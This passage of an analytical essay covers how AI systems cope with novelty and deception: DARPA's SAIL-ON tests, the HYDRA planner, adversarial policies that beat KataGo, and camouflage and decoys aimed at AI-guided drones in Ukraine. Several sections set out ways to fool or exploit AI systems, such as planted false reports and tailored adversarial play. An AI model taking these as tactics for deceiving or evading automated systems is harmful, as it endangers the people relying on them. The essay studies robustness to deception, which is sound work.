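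The theory helps developers decide whether to spend money on new sensors for imperceptible novelty or better models for ignored novelty. Decoys will often fall between the two categories because they resemble the real target in camera images but not in thermal ones.

Novelty and deception overlap but are not the same, so the theory is less helpful when the enemy repeats a trick. Once a system has encountered a perfect decoy, that decoy is part of its past experience, even if the system never identified it as fake. A second, identical decoy has a dissimilarity of zero from the first, so by definition it is not novel, but it can still draw another missile.

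### One extra kilometer and ten extra kilometers

Chadwick and colleagues use missile range to show which changes matter. Suppose enemy missiles fly at most 50 km in the planner's model, but one flies 51 km. Strictly speaking, this breaks an assumption, but it probably makes no difference, and small variations are normal in the real world. Chadwick and colleagues did not want to use their tests on such cases.

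But whether one kilometer matters depends on the route. A jet that stays 54 km from the launcher is safe from both missiles. A planner that looks for the shortest safe route may send the jet past at 50.5 km, where the extra kilometer of range puts it within reach. An enemy who knew the planner's assumption would need only a missile slightly better than the planner expects.

A missile range much longer than the planner assumes is dangerous even if the planner leaves a margin. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022), a set of conference slides, shows a planner's map that colors each area by risk and draws the danger zones from the assumed missile range. The real danger zones are larger. In the ring between the assumed and real boundaries, the map shows little risk, but the launchers can reach any aircraft that enters.

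An example with illustrative numbers, which do not come from the Navy's work, shows how this differs from noise. Suppose the jet passes at 54 km and any missile that can reach it destroys it. If range varies from shot to shot around an average of 50 km, with a standard deviation of 2 km, about 2.3 percent of missiles will reach the jet. In ten missions the planner loses 0.23 aircraft on average, which a commander might accept. If the missiles have been replaced by ones that always fly 60 km, the planner loses all ten aircraft.

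Now suppose the planner does learn, but only by averaging. It has records of 100 earlier missiles that flew about 50 km, and it adds each new one at 60 km. After ten losses its estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 50 + 10 \times 60}{110} \approx 50.9 \text{ km}$$

The planner still rates 54 km as safe. The average passes 54 km only after the planner has lost 67 aircraft. More old data makes this worse, because with 1,000 earlier records it would take 667 losses.

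A planner that instead tested whether its assumption still held would need only one loss. If missile ranges were normally distributed around 50 km with a standard deviation of 2 km, only about one shot in 3.5 million would reach 60 km, so the first missile to do so is strong evidence that something has changed.

### Detect, characterize, adapt

Good engineers would use a less naive average. They could keep only the last five records, for example, and the estimate would then pass 54 km after three losses. This method is a serious objection to the case for novelty because it needs no new theory and almost no computation.

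But it works only if missile range is what changed. A jet that flies 54 km from a launcher's last known position could also be lost because the launcher has moved, because the enemy has added another one, or because a fighter shot it down. A planner that attributes every loss to range will learn the wrong range. If the launcher has moved, the planner may then avoid the old position, which is now harmless, and fly close to the new one.

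In the steps Senator lists in DARPA's announcement, the system recognizes that the world has changed, characterizes how, adapts its response, and finally updates its model of the world. It characterizes the change before responding because the right response depends on what changed. If the missiles have a longer range, the planner should keep farther away from every launcher of that type, but if one launcher has moved, it should look for that launcher.

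*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly program that follows these steps with logical rules. The program keeps a list of actions, with the conditions and expected effects of each. Before its turn, it works out what the board should look like and compares that with the actual board. If another player does something not on the list, the program adds it as a new action. If an action fails although all its conditions hold, or succeeds although one of them does not, the program infers that the rules for that action have changed. It then updates its knowledge base and makes a new plan.

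One example is a new Monopoly rule that lets players stay in jail as long as they like if they pay a fee each time they collect rent. Averaging past games would not reveal this option, because no player had it. The rules also have a weakness, because the program can detect only what it can express in its own terms. Actions on a battlefield are more numerous than in Monopoly, and their conditions are less clear.

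### When noise looks like novelty

A system that treats every mismatch as a broken assumption will fail too. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose planning software was developed in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the surroundings. In the open sea the readings varied all the time, so the software kept reporting discrepancies between its sensors and its model. It could get trapped in constant replanning, which left the robot liable to freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its operators.

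To remedy this, the engineers grouped the robot's readings into ranges, so that it ignored noise by treating slightly different readings as the same state. Boult and colleagues' threshold *δ* has the same purpose. Ordinary variation sets off false alarms if the threshold is too low, and real changes go unnoticed if it is too high. In the missile example, an alarm at 54 km would go off for 2.3 percent of ordinary missiles, and one at 60 km would miss a new missile that flies 58 km.

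A novelty detector needs a model of noise, because a result expected once in 3.5 million shots can be judged too rare to be chance only if it is known how much ordinary missiles vary. The enemy's new missile is a novelty, although the scatter around its range is still noise.

### Does the novelty frame fit an enemy?

DARPA's announcement groups an enemy's surprises with weather and terrain. The obvious objection is that an enemy can react to what the planner learns, while weather and terrain cannot. If the planner learns to stay 65 km away from the launchers, for example, the enemy can put a launcher under the new route.

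Defenders of the frame can reasonably reply that in the first minutes after a change, the system often can't tell what caused it. A silent sensor may have frozen or been jammed, and either way the system has to notice the loss and manage without it. The eight levels also cover an enemy's equipment, behavior and goals. But they sort changes by what is different and leave out whether someone chose the change because of what the system does, which matters after those first minutes. An enemy could even set off a cautious system's novelty alarm on purpose to make it abandon its missions.

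DARPA drew the distinction more sharply in 2025. Its notice for SABER, the program on operational red teams, contrasts natural shifts in data with an adversary who controls the input (SAM Daily, 2025).

The Navy's own method is open to a different objection. Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the new missile ranges from normal distributions, the bell curves that engineers use for noise. In kilometers, with the mean first and the standard deviation second, they suggest

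$$R_{\text{easy}} \sim N(50,\,2) \qquad R_{\text{medium}} \sim N(55,\,2.5) \qquad R_{\text{hard}} \sim N(60,\,3)$$

If the planner assumes a range of 50 km, half of the easy draws give the missile a shorter range, which makes the mission easier. The paper even describes novelties as "a type of variation" that testers introduce after a given battle.

That timing is also the best defense of the method. The Navy's simulator runs campaigns, each a series of battles in the same setting, and a change can come partway through. If the new range then stays in place, the planner has to deal with an assumption that remains wrong rather than a range that varies from shot to shot. The bell curve represents the testers' uncertainty about which missile the enemy will have. Chadwick and colleagues began with fixed values and planned to use the curves later to make the tests more varied.

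The curve leaves out the enemy's ability to choose. A planner that has learned the medium distribution might stay 60 km away. A missile that flies more than 61 km comes up in less than 1 percent of draws, but an enemy who has discovered the 60 km rule and can obtain such a missile will use it every time.

DARPA required novelty generators to be unpredictable, but an unpredictable change is seldom the most harmful one. In the jamming game, insurgents who picked the worst unblocked trigger did about three times as much damage as those who kept drawing from a fixed mixture. In the Monopoly environment, which Thai and colleagues call adversarial, the other players try to bankrupt the program. But an outside team injected the rule changes, and the opponents did not select them to exploit the program, so such a test models surprise much better than deception.

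DARPA wanted to compare different approaches fairly, so it warned against generators biased toward or against any of them. A generator that targeted each system's particular weak points would have given each team a different test. DARPA did ask the generator teams to expose the implicit assumptions of existing AI programs, so a generator could target weaknesses that many systems share. An enemy would also study the particular system it faced.

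Boult and colleagues argue that any method of generating novelty is incomplete, because everything it can produce forms a closed world. Molineaux and colleagues offer a language that can generate endless changes to an environment from about 30 basic operations on its dynamics and others that alter its starting conditions. Every change is still limited to what those operations can build. Tests generated this way can show that a system fails to adapt, but not that it will adapt to whatever an enemy thinks of.

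### What DARPA wrote and what readers infer

In the SAIL-ON solicitation, DARPA says it focused on novelty because military operations typically involve novel situations, earlier methods had not coped with them, and military AI will have to. Senator added that collecting enough data would be impractical. The solicitation does not contrast novelty with noise or mention deception.

The argument that an enemy's behavior won't average out is an inference. It fits the definition of novelty and the Navy's scenario, and DARPA came close to stating it when it explained why GARD excluded general robustness to noise. But that explanation came from a different office and concerned altered inputs to classifiers, so it isn't a statement of SAIL-ON's rationale.

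The two programs divided the problem as follows.

| | GARD | SAIL-ON |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA office | Information Innovation Office | Defense Sciences Office |
| Planned length | 48 months | 42 months |
| What changes | The inputs to a model, or its training data | The world, other agents or the rules |
| Who supplies the change | Testers, from published attacks | Independent novelty generators |
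| Does the change target the system's weaknesses? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What counts as success | Recovering lost accuracy | Noticing the change and responding well |
| Military application | Excluded | A final demonstration |

GARD and SAIL-ON were both basic research, and DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists that program as complete. Neither program required its teams to face an enemy who watches a system and then invents the change that will hurt it most, which is roughly what the insurgents did when they went back to command wire. DARPA left game theory, strategy and models of other agents out of GARD because they were broad problems "more appropriate to other programs". SAIL-ON could include opponents, but its solicitation did not require them to behave this way.

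## What happened when AI systems were surprised in tests, 2020 to 2026

SAIL-ON's testers scored a system on whether it noticed that its world had changed and on how well it performed afterward. Neither score measures how well the system holds up against an enemy who learns how it adapts and exploits that. The program's tests produced a fair amount of evidence about detecting and adapting to change, mostly from games. The evidence about opponents who search for a weakness is less encouraging and comes mainly from outside the program.

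### Changed rules in Monopoly

In the Monopoly tests, a program played a series of games called a tournament. The tournament began under the normal rules, and at some point the testers introduced a change that lasted until the end. Kejriwal and Thomas explain that the program had to send a signal once it was confident that something was new. Testers compared its win rate before and after the change. They also looked separately at the last games, because a program might need several games to work out what to do.

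An early program detected 73.8 percent of the changes, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms, according to *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021). A team at the University of Southern California invented the changes and kept the missed ones secret so that the developers could not tailor their program to them. The program's win rate did not always fall when it missed a change, so some of the misses probably did not matter.

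*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports that another program had the best results on most measures in an independent evaluation. Several of the same researchers then worked on Thai and colleagues' logic-based program. Outside testers put that program through more than 60 changes, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. The testers hid the changes from the developers, and the developers hid their methods from the testers.

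Thai and colleagues' method characterizes a change by elimination. Suppose a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The program expects the player to have $450 left but observes $477. It tries every fine from $1 to $500, discards those that disagree with the observation, and is left with $23. From then on it plans with a fine of $23. (The logic solver was slow, so the team used faster Python code in the external tests.)

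The table gives percentages, averaged over three levels of difficulty in the external tests. Thai and colleagues ran the in-house comparison separately.

| What changed | Changes noticed | Wins before the change | Wins after the change | In-house: wins without adapting | In-house: wins with adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player's actions | 100 | 88 | 93 | 76 | 83 |
| Interactions between players | 100 | 84 | 82 | 73 | 90 |
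| Relations between properties | 93 | 93 | 90 | 68 | 82 |

The program missed only some of the hardest changes to relations, such as a rule that makes a player build on every property in a color group at once. A program that never acquires the whole group never encounters this rule, so what it could notice depended partly on how it happened to play.

Adapting raised the win rate by between 7 and 17 percentage points. The version that did not adapt still won at least 68 percent of its games, so on average the changes can't have been very damaging. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that the program doesn't model its opponents' strategies and call this the biggest area for improvement. The program might not have detected an opponent who kept to the rules but played differently.

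### Reversed gravity in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared programs with people in a research version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers designed one change for each of SAIL-ON's eight levels of novelty and applied it to five kinds of task, such as rolling an object into a pig. A program played between 1 and 40 normal game levels and then 40 changed ones, none of which could be solved without encountering the change. Forty-seven volunteers, none of them experienced players, played a shorter version with four changed game levels.

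People correctly detected the change in 96 percent of trials, usually on the first changed level. Datalab, a planner with hand-written strategies, was the best program at this, but it detected only about 45 percent of changes and needed about eight levels. The programs in this part of the test looked for a shift in how often they passed, a method that fails when a program's results stay the same. Pig Shooter, which only fires directly at the pigs, usually got the same result before and after a change and had the lowest detection rate.

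Gamage and colleagues tested how well several learning programs adapted. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error how good each possible action is. They ran it with its settings frozen, then with continued training, and then with NAPPING, an add-on designed for changed environments. The table gives the percentage of levels passed near the end of each trial, counting the last 2 of 4 changed levels for people and the last 20 of 40 for the programs.

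| What changed | People | Frozen DQN | DQN that kept training | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object has a new color | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 |
| A storm starts after the first shot | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity is reversed | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

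Ordinary retraining helped only a little, but the add-on helped a great deal with the fan and the magnets. It passed more of the magnetic levels than people did, though only after ten times as many attempts. The testers also told the learning programs when the change had happened, so the programs that adapted best never had to detect it.

The add-on failed on the last two rows because it couldn't change the trajectory calculator that the programs used to aim. The calculator came with the game and used its normal settings. The programs could learn to pick a different target or arc, but the calculator still computed paths for downward gravity. A program that fired at random passed 3 percent of the reversed-gravity levels, more than any of the others.

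Players don't always need to notice a change to adapt to it. In one set of levels, an upward draft became stronger, and volunteers who didn't notice did about as well as those who did. They only had to adjust their aim slightly, and some presumably did so without realizing that the game had changed.

### When lava becomes safe

Some changes make a task easier, and a learning system can miss them. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built *NovGrid*, a set of simple grid worlds in which a simulated agent has to reach a goal. In one, a door that opened with the yellow key now needs the blue key. In another, lava that used to end the game becomes harmless, which opens a shorter route.

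Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested how well different learning methods coped. Only some ways of exploring ever led the agent to the shortcut across the lava. In a separate comparison, averaged over only three runs, a system called Dreamer adapted fastest to the new key but never found the route across the safe lava. Dreamer learns a model of its environment and practices inside that model. WorldCloner, which also learns explicit rules about its environment, found the route faster than a standard method called PPO.

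Dreamer's old route still worked, so no failure prompted it to try another. A military planner could similarly keep sending aircraft around a missile launcher that the enemy has taken away, which is what the enemy intends when it leaves a dummy launcher in its place.

### Longer-range missiles in a military simulator

DARPA intended to evaluate SAIL-ON's systems in a military setting. DARPA's page for the completed program lists this goal but gives no results, and no program-wide report seems to be public. The closest published results are in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, a DARPA-sponsored 2024 conference paper by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues. Their experiment is a fuller version of the Navy's scenario with the jet and the missile launchers, though they do not present it as the program's final demonstration.

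Chao and colleagues compared two versions of a planner in a simulation where two aircraft have to destroy a radar station guarded by a missile launcher. One version keeps its original model of the world throughout, while the other, HYDRA, can revise its model after each battle. A campaign lasts 20 battles, and a random change appears in a random battle.

HYDRA first predicts how a battle will end, for example with both aircraft home and the target destroyed. Afterward it scores the difference between the prediction and the outcome, and a lost aircraft adds a penalty of 10. If the score passes a threshold, HYDRA looks for an explanation. It makes a small change to its model, such as adding one grid square to the missile's range, and checks whether the changed model would have predicted the outcome. If several changes explain the outcome equally well, it picks the smallest.

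In a simplified simulator, HYDRA corrected the missile range with one repair that took 74 seconds. Severe weather took three repairs in one campaign because it could have been almost anywhere along the route. The table shows HYDRA's results in the more realistic simulator, in percent.

| What changed | Change noticed | False alarms | Target destroyed before | Target destroyed after | Aircraft survival after |
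|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site that must not be hit is near the target | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| The missiles have a longer range | 100 | 22 | 78 | 9 | 64 |
| The target is harder to destroy | 100 | 17 | 83 | 64 | 93 |
| Severe weather lies on the route | 94 | 0 | 100 | 71 | 100 |

The version with the fixed model destroyed the target in every battle before the change and in none afterward. HYDRA's adaptation therefore helped, but how much depended on the change. In the first row, 5 percent is a good result, since the right response to a protected site is to call off the attack.

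The longer missile range is the Navy's original example of novelty, and Chao and colleagues compare it to the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane that was supposedly out of reach. HYDRA detected the new range every time and raised aircraft survival from 0 to 64 percent, but it rarely destroyed the target. In the simplified simulator, it always destroyed the target but lost one of the two aircraft in about half the battles. Chadwick and colleagues' scoring scheme gives a planner full marks only for destroying the target without losses, and half marks for aborting safely. About half of HYDRA's successes in the simplified simulator would therefore not have earned full marks.

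The false alarms show how hard it is to separate novelty from noise. In the realistic simulator, missiles sometimes miss and targets sometimes survive more hits than expected, even when nothing has changed. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA's model does not yet account for all of this variation. In the two rows with false alarms, the false-alarm rate equals the share of earlier missions in which the target survived. Either noise made those missions fail and set off the alarm, or false alarms led HYDRA to change plans that were working.

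HYDRA also had a short list of possible explanations. Engineers chose which parts of the model it could revise: weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites, missile ranges and the toughness of enemy targets. Each of the four changes in the table matches an item on that list. The experiment is good evidence that HYDRA can often pick an adequate explanation from a few candidates, but it isn't evidence that HYDRA could come up with a new one.

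Sometimes a wrong explanation still led to an adequate response. In the simplified simulator, when an advanced enemy fighter appeared, HYDRA could wrongly infer that the ground missiles had a longer range. It then moved its route away from the launcher, which happened to take it away from the fighter too. The new route would stop working as soon as the fighter followed.

### Beating a superhuman Go program under unchanged rules

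DARPA's SAIL-ON page gives Go as an example of a game with rigid rules at which AI surpasses the best human players. KataGo is a Go program that plays at that level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a second program, the adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. In the adversary's best-known attack, KataGo fails to protect a ring-shaped group of stones.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the training games, a form of adversarial training. The table shows how the attacks did before and after this training. A search step is roughly one line of play that KataGo considers before a move, so more steps mean stronger play.

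| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Attack | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 1 | Original | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before adversarial training | 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023, after adversarial training | 1 | Original | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2024, after further adversarial training | 65,536 | New | 56 percent |

The original attack won only 6 percent of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo, and none of 400 when KataGo searched more. But the researchers trained their adversary further, and it beat the updated program with the same kind of attack, centered on the side of the board instead of the corner. In one game, the adversary beat a version that used 100,000 search steps per move.

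In February 2024 the developer added more positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another version of the attack still won 56 percent of its games. That is well below the original attack's success rate, so the defense did help. Retraining may also have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but it has not removed the weakness. A different weakness, which involved passing a turn, was easier to fix, and the researchers patched it by hand.

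These results suggest that surprise does not require an open world. The board, rules and goal stayed the same, and both players could see every stone. KataGo had a correct model of the game but misjudged certain positions, and its opponent had learned how to reach them. A test of adaptation to new rules would not have revealed this weakness.

DARPA's definition of novelty includes broken assumptions about other agents, so it arguably covers the attack on KataGo. KataGo learned from games against itself, so its training in effect assumed opponents who play as it does, and the adversary broke that assumption. But the definition would not have helped KataGo much during a game. Most games of Go soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so an alarm for unfamiliar positions would go off constantly, and an alarm for broken rules would not go off at all. Repeated losses would show that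 something was wrong, but an army may not be able to withstand many losses.

Attacks tailored to an AI system seem to hurt its performance more than rule changes do. The Monopoly program that didn't adapt still won at least 68 percent of its games after rule changes that weren't designed to defeat it. KataGo won only 2.7 percent against a tailored attack, even though it was searching 4,096 steps per move under rules it had mastered. The games are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap is very large.

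The attackers did have a big advantage, because they could play as many practice games against KataGo as they liked. An enemy can't rehearse like this against a weapon unless it has captured or copied the software, and each failed attempt may get people killed.

### How well documented is the Marines' trick?

The Marines beat DARPA's detector in one day, without a copy of its software to practice on. The original source for the story is Root's account in Scharre's 2023 book. DARPA's biography of him, *Philip Root*, lists Squad X among the programs he managed, so he was in a good position to know. The story also doesn't flatter his program, which makes it more believable.

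DARPA has partly confirmed Scharre's account. A spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) said that he appeared to be describing an early Squad X prototype test. In the next experiment, the spokesperson said, the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The spokesperson gave no figures for either experiment.

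Business Insider's article adds that the Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, but neither it nor the Task & Purpose article gives the date, the type of sensor or the number of false alarms. Both describe what only five of the eight Marines did. By June 2019 Root had left the office where he ran Squad X, so the test probably took place before then.

A named witness and a cautious statement from the agency support the account of this event reasonably well. The event is good evidence that people can quickly find ways around a detector trained on a narrow set of movements, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens. DARPA's account of the next experiment would be more useful if DARPA had said whether the Marines were again trying to get past the sensor.

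### An enemy who exploits the adaptation

HYDRA's opponents did not know how it learned. An enemy who did could use that knowledge, even without finding any flaw in the software.

After the battle, HYDRA receives a news report that it has hit a protected site. It then calls off attacks when such a site is close to the target. An enemy who understood this could protect the radar station without firing a missile by planting a false report about a school next to it. HYDRA would have processed the report and responded as its designers intended.

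The enemy could also exploit how HYDRA revises missile ranges. Suppose it has a single missile that flies 60 km, while all its others fly 50 km. After one loss, a planner that assumes the longer range for every launcher will avoid 44 percent more area around each of them:

$$\frac{\pi \times 60^2}{\pi \times 50^2} = 1.44$$

If the new danger zones overlap, they may block every route to the target. (Chao and colleagues did not test either of these tricks.)

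Slower adaptation would force the enemy to use more resources on such tricks. HYDRA could wait for a second source before accepting a report, or for a third loss before changing its estimate for every launcher. But if the new missiles are real and common, waiting for the third loss means losing two more aircraft. SAIL-ON's measures reward programs that adapt quickly, but a deceiver benefits when a program responds quickly to little evidence. Testers would need to score a planner against both real and staged changes to find a good compromise.

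In the research on repeated games, the remedy is to add randomness to the learning. That isn't easy to apply to HYDRA, which has to decide whether a report is true as well as which action to take.

Most of the systems in these tests are small, specialized and old by late-2026 standards. A current multimodal model has learned from a vast number of descriptions of magnets, storms and fans, so it would probably recognize many of NovPhy's changes from a few screenshots. The low scores of the 2023 programs do not show what such a model can do. The Go results are harder to set aside on these grounds, because KataGo was already better than any person at Go when it was beaten.

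## Camouflage, decoys and new tactics against AI-guided drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Russian and Ukrainian soldiers have had many chances to see which targets each other's drones hit and which they miss. They can't rehearse against those drones at will, whereas the researchers who beat KataGo could play against it as often as they liked.

### Why drones recognize trucks

A pilot usually steers a strike drone by watching its video over a radio link, and a jammer can break that link. In France 24's article on zebra camouflage, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the spread of drones led both sides to invest in jamming, and that better jamming pushed developers toward drones that can operate without a link. It also pushed Ukraine back to an older method, connecting the drone to its pilot with a fiber-optic cable, much as Iraqi insurgents had gone back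 to command wire.

The American company Swift Beat makes the Hornet, the drone that seems to have prompted Russia's striped paint. The Hornet costs about $5,000 to $10,000 and can fly 150 km, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines*. Ukraine flew experimental Hornets in late 2025 and began using them in combat in the spring of 2026. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage from April 13 in which a Hornet with automated targeting strikes Russian trucks.

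The drone probably does not attack entirely on its own. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense innovation platform, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) explains that the drone's software may pick out targets in advance, which the operator then confirms or changes. One operator can supervise several drones this way. Most other drones have less autonomy. In July 2026, UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still described battlefield drones as flown by remote operators.

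The operator checks what the software flags, but perhaps nobody will look at a truck the software misses, especially when one person is supervising several drones. A disguise that hides a truck may therefore need to fool only the software, while a dummy must also fool the person who approves the strike.

### Stripes on trucks, tires on bombers

On May 30, 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a Russian KamAZ truck with black-and-white stripes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) showed trucks in two patterns, one with zebra-like stripes and one with leaflike swirls. The paint covered most of each truck, including the tires.

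The name "dazzle" comes from ship camouflage. In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised high-contrast patterns that made it hard for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's speed and heading, and so to aim a torpedo. The officer still knew he was looking at a ship, but the truck paint is supposed to prevent the software from recognizing a truck at all, so the naval record provides little evidence about whether the paint will work.

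Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the phase when a drone searches for targets by itself. If a truck looks odd enough, the software's confidence may stay below the level at which it would report a target. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 said instead that the Hornet uses its AI in the final phase of flight. In that case the stripes would probably achieve less, because software that only follows an object the operator has already chosen doesn't need to recognize it as a truck. High-contrast stripes might even make the truck easier to follow.

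No published count compares hits on striped and plain trucks. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on June 3 that his units would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as" (UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*). Kolesnyk had an interest in sounding confident, and he spoke only four days after the first report. The blogger on the Russian side also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, and his view is stronger evidence because it goes against his side's interest.

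Strike videos can't settle the question, because they show only the trucks that a drone found. The American jammers in Iraq posed the same problem, since records of explosions left out most of their successes. A useful test would compare the share of striped trucks on a road with their share among the trucks hit. Suppose 20 percent of the trucks on a road have stripes but only 5 percent of the trucks hit do. The relative risk for a striped truck would be

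$$\frac{0.05/0.20}{0.95/0.80} \approx 0.21$$

or about a fifth of the risk for a plain one. (These numbers are invented.) Even then, an analyst would have to check that the striped trucks weren't simply driving on safer roads.

Ukraine could counter the striped paint on Russian trucks in several ways. One is to use thermal cameras, which detect engine heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on them, though Reynolds added that this depends on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Developers can also retrain the classifier. Newdick points out that they could even train it to look for stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. The stripes almost certainly mark a truck as Russian and military, whereas a plain green truck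 might be civilian.

Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

Russia had tried a similar idea in 2023, when it laid car tires across the wings of bombers parked at its air bases. Newdick's publication guessed that the tires were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare what their camera sees with a stored image. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, cited the tires as an example of something that makes planes hard for many computer vision models to identify. Her example supports that explanation, but neither side has said how many missiles missed because of the tires.

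Besides using paint, Russian commanders were sending gun trucks to escort supply convoys by June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026). How well the escorts work probably depends on how high the Hornet drones fly. Ukraine's own gun teams had been effective against Russian Shahed attack drones until the Shaheds began flying thousands of feet up, out of the guns' range.

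### Mannequins

Soldiers used mannequins to fool human opponents in this war well before drones had much AI. Rivero (2024), in *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps*, describes a video from the early weeks of the invasion that shows mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv during a Russian assault. 112.ua's *Russians on the front line set up mannequins*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Russian troops later set out realistic mannequins, some with weapons, to draw attacks from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera.

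A Russian officer with the call sign Irgiz said that his soldiers took mannequins in camouflage with them when they entered the city of Kostiantynivka, and that this helped the Russian advance. Lenta.ru's *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* (2026) repeats the story from Krasnaya Zvezda, the Russian defense ministry's newspaper. One officer's account in his own side's official press is weak evidence that the mannequins made a difference.

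In November 2026, Russian forces began placing mannequins along roads in occupied territory to imitate mobile fire teams, the small crews that shoot at drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says the mannequins were meant to distract drones with machine vision. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) suggests that an AI system could mistake a dummy for a soldier and waste ammunition on it.

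This is the clearest reported case of a dummy aimed at an algorithm, but the claim about its purpose comes from the Ukrainian press. The dummies might equally be meant for human planners, who may route drones away from a road that seems defended. None of these reports describes a drone attacking a dummy. According to DonPress' *Z-канал показал, як армія рф пытається обмануть украинські дрони* (2026), a pro-war Russian channel showed the dummy positions publicly. This gave Ukrainian developers examples of what to look for.

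Retraining might be harder with mannequins than with stripes, which make a truck look unusual. A good mannequin looks like a soldier, and a single daylight image may not contain enough detail to tell them apart. A thermal camera could help, since an unheated mannequin has no body heat. Software that checks for movement over several seconds could also help.

Some soldiers have instead made themselves look not worth attacking. In ArmyInform's *Among the Dead It's Hard to Spot One Pretending* (2026), a Ukrainian airborne officer near Pokrovsk said that Russian infantrymen play dead among the many corpses there when drones are nearby. In Bell and Whaley's terms, this is repackaging, like the Marine's cardboard box. It works on a human drone pilot, who has to decide which bodies are worth a drone.

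### Dummy vehicles, launchers and drones

Ukraine built wooden copies of its Leopard 2 tanks, and in 2024 one of them drew a strike by a Lancet, a Russian drone that circles before diving onto a target. Euromaidan Press (2025), relaying a Forbes article, adds that cruder copies of other vehicles were unlikely to fool anyone close by but could still mislead a distant reconnaissance drone.

Decoys often have to match the heat, movement and emissions of real equipment as well as its appearance. Some dummies contain heat sources so that they resemble vehicles on thermal cameras, and Ukraine has used mock Starlink satellite terminals to draw fire away from real ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*. Ukrainian air-defense crews keep a team near a decoy to move it as a real unit would, and they limit radio and radar emissions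 from the real launchers so that a silent dummy doesn't stand out. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* explains that a decoy is useful even if the enemy eventually identifies it, because the delay gives the real unit time to fire or leave.

A decoy may still work after the enemy recognizes it as a fake. In December 2026, Ukrainian drone operators found a conspicuous dummy of a Russian launcher called the Kozerog. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a Russian practice of placing such dummies near real equipment that is much better hidden. The dummy seems meant to distract a person searching the area, who may stop looking after finding one target. Brüggmann (2026) writes in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that China is delivering more and more inflatable models of military equipment to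 Russia to lure Ukrainian drones.

Russia sends unarmed drones along with its armed Shaheds to exhaust Ukrainian air defenses. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine and as much as 75 percent of new drones from one Russian factory. The estimates came from a Ukrainian electronics expert and an anonymous person familiar with Russian production. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, which carries the AP's findings, adds that radar, sharpshooters and electronics experts could not distinguish the deadly drones from the decoys.

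Some decoys also gather information. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes one with a live camera that locates the air defenses shooting at it and relays their positions to Russia. Shooting at that decoy therefore uses up Ukrainian ammunition and can also lead to a missile strike on the air defenses.

### False calls for help

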